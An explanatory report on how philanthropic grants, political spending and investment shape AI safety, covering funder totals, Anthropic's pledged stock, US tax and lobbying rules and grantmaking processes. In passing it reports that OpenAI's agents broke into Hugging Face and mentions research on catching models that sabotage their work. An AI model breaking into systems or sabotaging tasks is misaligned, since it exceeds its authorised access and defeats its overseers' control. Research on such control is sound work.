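# Grants, political spending and impact investing as ways for funders to influence AI safety

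## What are the three routes, and who is paying for what?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. It includes technical research, such as methods for finding out what a model will do before its release, and policy, such as laws that require companies to test their models. A few philanthropists began paying for this work in the mid-2010s. By 2026, one funder was on course to commit more than $1 billion to it in a single year, and shareholders of one AI company had promised many times that sum to good causes of all kinds.

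Someone with money who wants AI to develop safely can use it in three ways, which differ in what the money buys.

A grant is money that a funder gives an organisation or a person to do particular work. The funder gets no financial return and owns nothing afterwards. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, says in its update *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users.

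Funders use political spending to try to influence decisions by lawmakers and voters. The money pays for lobbying, public advocacy on an issue and election campaigns. A funder can spend a great deal without changing any decision.

An impact investment is meant to produce a social benefit as well as a financial return. The investor gets part ownership of a company, with any votes and board seats that come with the shares, and an early enough investment may determine whether the company exists.

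Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, have funded frontier AI companies through both grants and investment. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Both recipients were young companies that professed a strong concern for safety. The grant gave the couple no stake in OpenAI, but the investment gave them Anthropic shares, which they moved into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 so that any large profit would go back into philanthropy.

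### How to measure what the money does

Leverage is the natural measure for comparing the routes. It is the change a funder causes in some outcome, divided by what that change cost the funder.

leverage = (outcome with the money − outcome without the money) ÷ net cost

Net cost is what the funder pays out, minus any tax savings and financial returns. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the money. Additionality is the part of the result that happened only because of the money.

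Suppose a funder gives $3 million to a research group, which uses it to employ ten researchers for a year. Without this gift, another donor would have paid for six of them, so the counterfactual is six researcher-years and the additionality is four. If the gift also cuts the funder's tax bill by $1 million, its net cost is $2 million and the leverage is two researcher-years per million dollars. A funder who took credit for all ten researchers and ignored the tax saving would calculate 3.3. However, the other donor still has its money. If it hires six researchers elsewhere, the funder's gift has added ten researchers in total, though only four at the group it chose.

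Funders can't observe what would have happened without their money, and the reason this is hard to estimate depends on the route. With grants, the doubt is usually whether another funder would have paid. A well-known laboratory has several possible backers, but a project that exists only because a funder found someone to run it would have had no other. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that many of the organisation's best grants went to projects that would not otherwise have existed. He also describes its usual rule of shifting money between causes until the last dollar in each does about the same amount of good. Because that rule is about marginal dollars, it gives little guidance on whether to spend a year of staff time creating something that nobody can fund yet.

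In an election, funders pay to change a probability, such as a candidate's chance of winning, and the other side reacts. In *The Flood*, an essay on political money in AI, Leicht argues that conspicuous spending by one camp attracts counterspending, and that opponents can cancel its effect at a fraction of the price. The original funder then gets a smaller change in that probability for the same money.

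Dividing effect by net cost can be misleading for investments. Shares that earn the normal market return cost their owner almost nothing in the end, so even a trivial effect produces an enormous ratio. The main question is then whether the purchase had any effect, since somebody else would probably have bought the same shares.

Leverage also depends on when the money arrives. Coefficient Giving reasons that money today is worth more to organisations than the same money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Money that a charity can spend now therefore should not be added to stock that someone has promised to donate later, although press accounts of AI philanthropy often combine them.

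### The money that funders already give

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Tuna and Moskovitz. Forbes India puts Moskovitz's personal fortune at about $11 billion and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, at roughly another $10 billion. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare. More than $200 million of that came from other donors.

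It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The pace seems to have surprised the organisation, since Berger had warned in March that its AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of these commitments cover several years, such as a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

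The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026 whose figures are often best guesses, lists about a dozen funders. By its figures, Coefficient Giving supplied over 70% of the 2025 total, though the digest counts some money twice where one funder gives through another. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and recommends grants to them, directed over $60 million in 2025 and may reach $350 million in 2026, judging by the first half of the year. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million and plans to give $100 million.

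The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the billionaire investor Jaan Tallinn finances, made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025 and planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. The fund matters more for what it supports than for its size, because Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, restrictions that a company's own foundation would have obvious reasons to avoid supporting.

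The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is at an earlier stage. By the summer it had announced about $130 million in grants and a plan to give away $1 billion during 2026. Its causes include life sciences, the economic effects of AI and support for communities. AI safety might receive $250 million of this, though that figure is the digest's guess. The foundation has also committed $25 billion, but has not said over how many years it will pay.

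### Anthropic's pledged stock

The largest sums are promises of shares in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Four pools of stock are supposed to go to the public good, and the table values them all at $87.64 a share, the closing price on 23 November. The sums for employees, the company match and the founders were estimated at other share prices and converted to this one.

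| Pool | Value at $87.64 | How firm it is | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | about $74 billion | The fund has the shares, and Anthropic owns the fund | No timetable for distributions |
| Employee pledges | about $21 billion | Depends on employees following through | After a lock-up of up to 180 days, so by mid-May 2027 |
| Company match on those pledges | about $49 billion | Anthropic has reserved shares for it | When employees donate |
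| Founders' pledges | about $118 billion | Voluntary and revocable | Up to 365 days, so by 18 November 2027, with part available after about 180 days |

The Public Benefit Fund already holds 846.8 million Anthropic shares, which was 5% of the company as of 30 June, counting shares not yet issued. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half, next at about $124.50 a share. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which has not yet explained who will govern it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* lists donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular populations and help with AI's effects on jobs as possible uses. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving in any country.

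About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the employee scheme. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share that newer staff pledge. This match is the closest thing here to a binding obligation, because Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares for pledges that employees made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Anthropic owes the match only if the employees donate. Most cannot donate yet because a lock-up (an agreement not to sell or give away shares for a set period after a listing) covers the bulk of their stock until the spring of 2027, though it could end somewhat earlier, once the company reports its first-quarter results. Even then, the shares may go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends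 grants later, with no minimum amount to grant each year.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their personal holdings. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled amounts, dates or recipients. They could give the stock away and still control the company. Through a special share, they together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each founder can keep a say in how those votes are cast with as little as 2% of the ordinary shares he or she held at the listing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

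None of these pools is reserved for AI safety. Employees choose their own causes, and AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes charities in fields from global health to animal welfare that are preparing to seek their donations. UA.News, summarising interviews by TechCrunch, expects much of the money to go to AI safety research and groups close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to choose between charitable causes. That is plausible given who works at Anthropic, but nobody has estimated the amount.

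The same caution applies to the most quoted forecast. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger projected about $40 billion a year in new American giving from AI wealth. The figure covers philanthropy of every kind and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Nobody has committed to giving that amount, and Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger offered the figure as the output of a model.

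Stan also notes that if the next wave of money for groups like Redwood Research comes from AI shares, independent scrutiny of AI companies will rise and fall with their market value. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of its outside investigators after its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI as well, and asks how likely it is that the leading companies lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter quoted an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Smaller falls matter too. Between the first day of trading and the close two sessions later, the combined estimated value of the benefit fund, the employee pledges and the match fell by $12 billion, about twelve times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit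 to AI safety in 2026.

### The money on the other side

Part of the AI industry is spending money on politics to get lighter regulation. Its best-known group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The industry has long wanted preemption from Congress, meaning a federal law that would override many of the states' own laws on AI. Leading the Future's main opponent is Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The two fought over the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. By Leicht's count, $19 million was spent there on behalf of Alex Bores, the candidate safety advocates preferred, but he lost.

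Anthropic is on the side of regulation, so the dispute is not simply between companies and charities. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Unlike nearly all of the stock in the table, this money has left the company's account.

Coefficient Giving's commitments in August alone were almost nine times Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, but charitable money of that kind cannot lawfully pay for election campaigns. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the industry's political money with the whole of AI safety philanthropy. *Open Thread 451*, a reader bulletin on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that institutions and billionaires already fund most of the obvious safety projects, while candidates and some partisan groups cannot accept certain institutional money and need small donors. Leicht expects many newly rich employees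 of AI companies to fill part of this gap by spending on politics directly. Anthropic's shares began trading only after the November 2026 midterm elections, but the lock-up on its employees' stock will end in time for the 2028 presidential primaries.

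## What may each kind of money legally buy, and what does it cost the giver?

US tax law gives donors the biggest savings on gifts with the tightest political restrictions. A donor can deduct a gift to a charity from taxable income, but the charity may not help anyone win an election and may lobby only a little. A donor who pays for unlimited lobbying or for campaign advertisements gets no deduction. Funders who want to do several of these things usually set up or support several kinds of organisation. The table gives the federal rules, with the contribution limits for the 2026 elections.

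| Vehicle | What it may fund | Main limits | What the public can see | Tax for the giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, a 501(c)(3) | Research, education, some lobbying | No election campaigning; lobbying often capped at $1 million a year or less | Spending, but not donors' names | Deductible up to 60% of income for cash, 30% for appreciated stock |
| Private foundation, also a 501(c)(3) | Grants, and loans or equity stakes with a charitable purpose | No lobbying or election campaigning; must pay out about 5% of its assets a year | Donors, grants and investments | Deductible up to 30% of income for cash, 20% for appreciated stock |
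| Donor-advised fund | Grants, mostly to public charities | No election campaigning; no payout minimum | The sponsor's grants, but not who recommended them | Same as a public charity |
| Social welfare organisation, a 501(c)(4) | Lobbying, issue advocacy, some election work | Election work may not be its primary activity; no gifts to candidates | Spending, but usually not donors | No deduction, but no gift tax, and no capital gains tax on donated stock |
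| PAC | Gifts to candidates and other election spending | Takes up to $5,000 a year from each person | Donors above $200 | No deduction; donated stock counts as sold |
| Super PAC | Election spending independent of candidates | No limit on amounts; no coordination with candidates | Donors above $200 | No deduction; donated stock counts as sold |
| Candidate's campaign | Staff, events, advertising | $3,500 from each person per election | Donors above $200 | No deduction; donated stock counts as sold |
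| Philanthropic LLC | Any of the above, and ordinary investments | The limits that apply to each recipient | Little beyond what recipients report | No deduction until it gives to a charity |

### How much a charity may lobby

The default rule is that lobbying may be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities. Venable's *Lobbying* (2026), a law firm's guide for nonprofits, calls that test vague, and a charity can replace it with a formula by making what lawyers call the 501(h) election. The charity files a one-page form, and from then on only its spending counts. IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the scale:

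- 20% of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its exempt purposes
- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of everything above $1.5 million, until the lobbying limit reaches $1 million

A charity that spends $5 million a year may therefore put $400,000, or 8%, into lobbying. The limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $70 million for Redwood Research. If Redwood spends that evenly over two years, it could use less than 3% of the money for lobbying under this formula. Only a quarter of the limit may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators, so the maximum for that is $250,000, according to PolicyRisk, a database of US law.

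A charity that goes over its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it may lose its exemption if it lobbies too much over a four-year period. Penalties under the default test are less predictable. According to the IRS, a charity that loses its exemption for lobbying owes 5% of that year's lobbying spending, and managers who approved the spending knowing it would likely lead to that loss can owe another 5%.

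These limits are less restrictive than they may seem, because the formula counts only attempts to influence specific legislation as lobbying. A charity can usually publish a balanced analysis of an AI bill, answer a congressional committee's written request for technical advice, or comment on an agency's draft rule without using any of its allowance.

### Foundations and donor-advised funds

A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company. It can't make the 501(h) election, and it pays a 20% tax on any money it spends on lobbying. It can still support charities that lobby, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. A general grant avoids the tax because the charity decides how to use the money. A grant to a particular project can't exceed the part of the project's budget that isn't for lobbying. If a $500,000 project includes $100,000 of lobbying,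 the foundation can give up to $400,000.

Foundations may also give to a 501(c)(4) or a company for charitable work, but the tax code then requires them to exercise "expenditure responsibility". The foundation must investigate the recipient beforehand, sign an agreement that forbids lobbying and campaigning with the money, collect reports on how the recipient spent it and report to the IRS. Many foundations avoid these requirements by giving only to public charities.

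A programme-related investment is a loan or equity stake that a foundation makes mainly for its charitable purpose. Producing income can't be a significant purpose, though the investment may make a profit. A foundation could, for example, lend $2 million at low interest to a start-up that builds tools for testing AI models. The loan counts toward the foundation's required annual payout, and when the start-up repays it, the required payout rises by the amount repaid.

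Donor-advised funds are simpler for the giver. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in, and the charity that runs the account, called the sponsor, then owns the money and makes the grants. Sponsors can support groups that aren't public charities if they follow procedures similar to a foundation's, but many don't offer this. The donor also gets more privacy, because a foundation's public tax return lists its donors and grants, while a sponsor's return doesn't match its grants to the people who recommended them.

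The donor can't take the money back from either one. An Anthropic employee who puts all their shares into a donor-advised fund in 2027 can't use them for the 2028 elections.

### Advocacy groups and donors who stay anonymous

A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* explains that it may also campaign if that is not its primary activity. The IRS has never defined "primary" as a percentage. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations*, a group that spends as much as 49% on campaigns is reading the rule aggressively. On that reading, each dollar that a donor restricts to issue work still allows the group to spend almost a dollar of someone else's money on elections.

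A 501(c)(4) cannot give directly to a candidate, according to Ballotpedia, but it can give to a super PAC. The super PAC must name its donors, but voters will see the name of the 501(c)(4) and usually not the names of the people who fund it. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* suggests this relative anonymity as one explanation for the growth of campaign activity by such groups. Since 2020, most 501(c)(4)s have not had to give their donors' names even to the IRS, though federal election rules may require them to name people who give money for particular election communications.

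Public First Action has used this arrangement to pass at least $5.5 million to super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. That money must have come from undisclosed donors, because Anthropic, the only donor publicly known at the time, had barred the use of its $20 million for federal elections. Transformer, an AI news publication whose main donor is Coefficient Giving, contrasts this with Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, which names all of its donors. But Leading the Future also funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which keeps its other donors private. The arrangement is legal and common in Washington, but it is awkward for a group whose leading demand of AI companies is transparency, and opponents can use the secrecy against the candidates the group supports.

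### Money for elections, and who may not give it

Hard money is a contribution made directly to a candidate's campaign, which then decides how to use it. In the 2026 elections, an individual could give a candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across the primary and the general election (Inside Political Law, *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026*, 2025). Those limits ran until 3 November 2026. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, adjusts them for inflation in odd-numbered years. The law doesn't limit how many candidates one person may support, so giving the maximum to 50 candidates would cost $350,000.

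The cap constrains AI donors. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that the median single gift from an Anthropic employee was exactly $3,500.

A traditional PAC pools gifts of up to $5,000 a year from each person. Once it meets the Federal Election Commission's (FEC) tests for supporting several candidates, it can give each of them $5,000 per election. A donor can also give a national party committee up to $44,300 a year for general use, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). None of these routes lets one person give millions of dollars, but a super PAC can accept unlimited money from individuals, companies and unions.

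Federal contractors may not contribute to federal candidates, parties or super PACs. The ban runs from the start of contract negotiations until the work is finished or the negotiations end. It matters in AI because many AI companies sell to government agencies. It doesn't cover employees' personal gifts or a PAC that employees fund voluntarily. Transformer reports that Perplexity, an AI search company with government contracts, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through an entity called Perplex AI. The legality of such a gift depends largely on whether the entity is really separate from the contractor and uses its own money.

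Foreign nationals may not spend money on any federal, state or local election in the US, either directly or through someone else. The term includes foreign companies and nonprofits, as well as people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. A researcher in San Francisco on a temporary visa therefore can't give a candidate $50. The ban doesn't cover research or most issue advocacy. Macroscopic, the Swiss nonprofit, could pay for an American study of AI liability law but not for an advertisement supporting a candidate who wants to enact such a law.

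### The philanthropic LLC

A limited liability company (LLC) is an ordinary business form that became well known in philanthropy when Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative as one in 2015. An LLC can use the same funds to make grants, pay lobbyists, give to a super PAC and buy shares in a start-up. It has no minimum payout and doesn't have to publish a list of its grants. It can also hold a large stake in a company, whereas a foundation and its insiders together generally may not own more than 20% of a company's voting stock.

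An LLC's owners give up the tax advantages of a charity in return. They normally pay tax on the LLC's gains as if the gains were their own, and they get a deduction only when the LLC gives to a charity. Until then they can take the money back, so moving assets into an LLC is closer to announcing an intention to give than to making a gift.

Giving through an LLC doesn't get a donor around the limits on hard money. The FEC normally treats a gift to a candidate from an LLC with a single individual owner as the owner's gift, and an LLC that chooses to be taxed as a corporation can't give to candidates at all. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is also an LLC, so only the company's own promise keeps the fund's equity out of politics.

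### Britain and the European Union

Charities in England and Wales have no fixed limit on lobbying. They may campaign to change a law if the change would advance their charitable purpose, but campaigning can't become the only thing they ever do, and they may not support a party or candidate. Before a general election, a charity that spends more than £10,000 on activity that could reasonably be seen as intended to influence voters must notify the Electoral Commission. In the EU, organisations must join the Transparency Register to meet commissioners or get lobbying passes to the Parliament. A nonprofit on the register publishes its budget and names any funder that contributes more than €10,000 and more than 10% of that budget. In Washington, registered lobbyists and their employers report spending or fees every quarter, but a 501(c)(4) can keep most of its funders private. An American donor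 could therefore lose anonymity by funding a large share of an advocacy group's work in Brussels.

### What $1 million costs after tax

The net cost of a gift depends on two tax rules that took effect in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* explains that donors can deduct only charitable giving above 0.5% of their adjusted gross income. Donors in the top tax bracket, 37%, also lose 2/37 of their deductions. Kraschel and York's *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* points out that this lowers the tax saving on each deducted dollar from 37 cents to 35.

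Take a donor with $5 million of income who gives $1 million in cash to a public charity.

- Floor: 0.5% × $5,000,000 = $25,000
- Gift above the floor: $1,000,000 − $25,000 = $975,000
- Deduction after the 2/37 reduction: $975,000 × 35/37 = $922,297
- Tax saved: $922,297 × 37% = $341,250
- Net cost: $1,000,000 − $341,250 = $658,750

The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Overall limitation on itemized deductions*, sets the reduction at 2/37 of the donor's itemised deductions or of their income above the top-bracket threshold, whichever is less. This donor's income exceeds the threshold by more than $4 million, so the reduction applies to the whole deduction. Under the 2025 rules, the same gift would have cost $630,000. State income tax could lower the cost further.

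A gift to a 501(c)(4) brings no deduction, so a donor who spends $658,750 can give it only $658,750. A charity gets about 1.52 times as much for the same after-tax cost. The lobbying group is therefore the better choice for a donor who thinks a dollar of lobbying does twice as much good as a dollar of research, but the charity is better for one who thinks it does 20% more.

The tax advantage can disappear for smaller gifts. Someone with $3 million of income whose only charitable gift is $15,000 saves nothing, because the whole gift falls within the floor. The floor applies every year, so a donor who gives two years' money at once is subject to it only once, which would save the donor in the main example $8,750. A donor-advised fund makes this easy because it can still pay out the grants over two years.

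### How appreciated stock changes the sum

Many potential AI donors hold shares that cost them almost nothing. If they sell, they owe federal capital gains tax of up to 23.8%. If they give the shares away instead, the tax treatment depends on who receives them. A charity can sell the shares without paying tax, and the donor can deduct their full market value if he or she has held them for more than a year. A donor who gives shares to a 501(c)(4) owes no tax on the gain but gets no deduction. A donor who gives shares to a political organisation, including a candidate's campaign or a super PAC, owes tax as if he or she had sold them (OpenJurist, *26 USC 84*).

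Suppose the donor in the example gives shares now worth $1 million that originally cost the donor nearly nothing. Before any deduction, the gift costs the donor $762,000, the amount that would have been left after federal tax if the donor had sold the shares.

| Recipient of $1 million | Net cost if the gift is cash | Net cost if the gift is stock |
|---|---|---|
| Public charity | $658,750 | $420,750 |
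| 501(c)(4) | $1,000,000 | $762,000 |
| Super PAC | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Giving stock makes both kinds of nonprofit cheaper to support, but it helps the charity proportionally more. For the $420,750 that the charity gift costs, the donor could give a 501(c)(4) about $552,000 of stock. Lobbying would therefore have to do 1.81 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice, up from 1.52, and a super PAC would have to do 2.38 times as much. These ratios are close to the maximum, because most shares cost their owners something. jefftk (2025) estimates in *Don't Sell Stock to Donate* that an ordinary donor giving $10,000 adds about $1,000 to the gift by giving shares instead of selling them first.

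These figures also hold only if the donor would otherwise have sold the shares. Under current law, heirs owe no income tax on gains that built up before the owner's death. So for someone who would have kept the shares for life, giving them to a charity or a 501(c)(4) saves no capital gains tax, and giving them to a super PAC creates a $238,000 tax bill that no one would otherwise have owed.

A 501(c)(4) that has investment income and campaign spending in the same year owes tax on the smaller of the two at the top corporate rate, now 21%. A group that sold $1 million of donated stock and spent $400,000 on campaigns that year could owe $84,000. Arnold & Porter's *Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare and Political Organizations* (2016) recommends selling the shares the year before the group campaigns.

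Gifts to private foundations have tighter deduction limits. Deductions for gifts of stock are capped at 20% of income, so a donor with $5 million of income could deduct up to $1 million. Donors can carry any excess forward for five years, according to CPA Practice Advisor. For shares with no public market, donors can generally deduct only what the shares originally cost, so founders and employees who want to fund a foundation have a tax reason to wait until their company is listed.

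An employer's match can matter more than any of these tax rules, because companies commonly match only gifts to charities. If Anthropic's three-for-one match has that limit, a longer-serving employee who gives $1 million of matched stock sends $4 million to charity at a personal cost of $420,750. A 501(c)(4) would then have to do more than seven times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

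## How do grants change AI safety, and what has been shown for them?

A grant pays for people's time, computers and office space. Whether that makes AI safer depends on later steps that the funder mostly doesn't control. For example, Redwood Research can use a grant to hire researchers, who may find a better way to catch an AI model that is sabotaging its assigned work. The method reduces risk only if the companies that train the most capable models adopt it and it still works on the models they train next.

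### What a grant can set in motion

AI companies pay for safety research that improves their products or protects their reputations. Grants are most likely to add something where companies have little reason to pay, for example because the work is far from any product. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $165,000 for technical research in agent foundations, a theoretical field that tries to describe goal-directed systems mathematically. Probably no company would have paid for this research, but its quality is hard to judge because years may pass before anyone can use it.

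Other grants bring people into the field. MATS, a research fellowship, gives each participant a stipend, computing power and a mentor who already works on AI safety. The funder hopes some fellows will do research they would not otherwise have done, or start organisations that employ others.

Grants also pay for people who examine AI companies from outside. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $548,000 for METR, which measures what AI models can do, $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which tracks companies' safety practices, and $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. An evaluator funded by grants can publish findings that a company dislikes without losing income from that company, although it may still need the company's permission to test an unreleased model.

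Finally, funders pay to put people who understand AI into government. The Horizon Fellowship places them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. A legislator voting on a bill about model testing then has someone in the office who can explain what the tests measure.

Even people who want safer AI disagree about whether such fellowships work. In a 2025 discussion of *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Michael Dickens wrote that what he could find about Horizon had made him sceptical of its effectiveness. Another commenter, tlevin, who has recommended donating to Horizon, replied that the jobs fellows hold soon afterwards are a better measure than their public work, and that Horizon does well by that measure. Public work is a poor measure, as tlevin says, because much of a congressional aide's work is private. But a good job afterwards shows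 only that employers like the fellows, not that any law is better or that the office would otherwise have hired someone who knew less.

Another objection concerns who chooses the experts. When a private programme pays for someone to work in a legislator's office, its donors gain some influence over the advice that legislator hears. Each successful placement adds to this concern, so counting placements can't resolve it.

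### Requests for proposals

Coefficient Giving employs specialists who look for projects to fund in particular fields. To attract more proposals of some kind, they can publish a request for proposals that describes the work they hope to fund. Applicants typically send a plan and a budget. Staff reject the weakest applications, and a grant investigator assesses each of the others by questioning the applicant, asking other experts about the work and estimating how much it would help. The investigator then recommends a sum to more senior colleagues. If the recipient later asks for more money, staff review what it did with the first grant.

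The public sees little of this reasoning. Open Philanthropy's page on four early grants to Redwood names the investigator, gives the $9.42 million total and describes Redwood's work in one sentence. Redwood's staff reviewed the page before publication.

Many public agencies and traditional foundations publish a scoring sheet instead. For example, some US programmes for homeless people have given a rehousing project up to 8 points for providing the apartments it promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Applicants know in advance what counts, and outsiders can check why an applicant won. As of 2025, the large AI safety funders judged most applications for AI policy work without such a sheet.

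A scoring sheet works best when a funder can count the results it wants. Nobody can count the AI disasters that a policy paper prevented, and a funder that scored papers by citations would get papers that researchers like to cite. Staff who use their own judgement can fund an unusual idea that would score badly, but outsiders can't easily tell good judgement from a preference for familiar people and kinds of work.

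### The S-process

SFF has no large staff of grant investigators. It borrows the judgement of a panel and uses software to turn the panel's opinions into sums of money. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the method, and the S stands for "simulation". A round works as follows:

1. An organisation applies and tries to win a speculation grant, an early payment that an adviser to the fund can approve without waiting for the full round. An applicant without one rarely gets into the round.
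2. Tallinn, who provides the money, chooses the panel. In 2025 it had twelve members, called recommenders: six for the main track, three for a track on fairness and three for one on freedom.
3. Each recommender draws a curve for each application, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding.
4. The recommenders meet, argue about their differences and revise their curves.
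5. Tallinn draws curves of his own, which determine how much of the budget each recommender controls.
6. The software simulates the spending. In the version that SFF used in 2021, the recommenders took virtual turns, each giving $1,000 to whichever organisation could make best use of it by that recommender's curves.
7. Tallinn makes final adjustments and decides what to pay.

Suppose one recommender controls $300,000 and likes two laboratories. She thinks the first dollar to laboratory X is worth 10 units of good, and that the value falls steadily to zero at $400,000. For laboratory Y, the value starts at 6 and reaches zero at $600,000. If x and y are the grants in thousands of dollars, the next dollar is worth:

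- at X: 10 × (1 − x/400)
- at Y: 6 × (1 − y/600)

The software gives the first $160,000 to X, because each of those dollars is worth more than 6 there. It then divides the rest so that the next dollar stays equally valuable at both. X ends up with $200,000 and Y with $100,000, and another dollar to either would be worth 5.

Because each recommender spends separately, an organisation benefits more from one enthusiastic recommender than from majority support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for stopping the development of superhuman AI, was due $1.61 million in the 2025 round, including $1.56 million from the three freedom recommenders. A committee that voted on each grant might well have turned MIRI down. The software also gives weight to broad support by adding an artificial recommender whose curves are the average of everyone's. This artificial recommender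 accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, a technical research group.

The method also rewards applicants for asking for more. If laboratory Y persuades the recommender that it could use $1.2 million instead of $600,000, its curve falls more slowly and its grant rises from $100,000 to about $117,000, even though its first dollar does no more good. Recommenders can adjust for this if they notice it.

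Tallinn's spending seems to respond to what the panel finds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $21 million for the first half of 2023, against an estimate of $10 million. The 2025 round also far exceeded its estimate of $10 million to $20 million. About 86% of the 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

A full SFF grant round takes six to eight months, according to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Most recipients of speculation grants get their money within a month of approval, which helps small groups that could otherwise run out of cash while they wait.

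About $9.7 million of the announced 2025 total was in matching pledges, which SFF pays only if the organisation raises money elsewhere. FAR.AI's $919,000 included $719,000 in matching pledges. SFF wants the pledges to make organisations less dependent on it. But a match adds to the effect of an outside donor's gift only if, without that gift, Tallinn would have kept the money or spent it less well.

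Other donors deciding where to give next may learn more from the simulations SFF runs after a round than from its original grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows how the panel's curves would have divided another $15 million. METR would have received $1.21 million more, FAR.AI $610,000 and MATS $220,000. These figures are still opinions, and an organisation can do well in the S-process without any evidence that its earlier grants worked.

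### Where the largest sums went

Coefficient Giving's grants to well-known organisations are many times larger than SFF's.

| Recipient | What it does | From Coefficient Giving | From SFF in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Research on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy | $36.6 million in 2025; staff later recommended over $70 million more | Not on the published list |
| MATS | Research fellowships | Nearly $40 million in 2025 | $289,000 |
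| BlueDot Impact | Courses on AI safety | $25.6 million in 2025 | Not on the published list |
| FAR.AI | Technical safety research | Unclear share of more than $30 million from several funders | $919,000, mostly conditional |

The figures for SFF come from its own announcement, but those for Coefficient Giving are less certain. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*, an entry in a database that copies funders' records, lists $23.6 million over two years from May 2025, which could be the largest part of the $40 million. The site marks the entry as having failed a source check, so the funder needs to confirm the exact sum.

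Redwood's 2025 grant was almost four times its four early grants combined. Other donors can infer from repeated increases like this that the funder's staff were satisfied, but not why. A donor who follows a large funder for that reason has not independently assessed the grantee.

### Do talent programmes bring in people who would not have come anyway?

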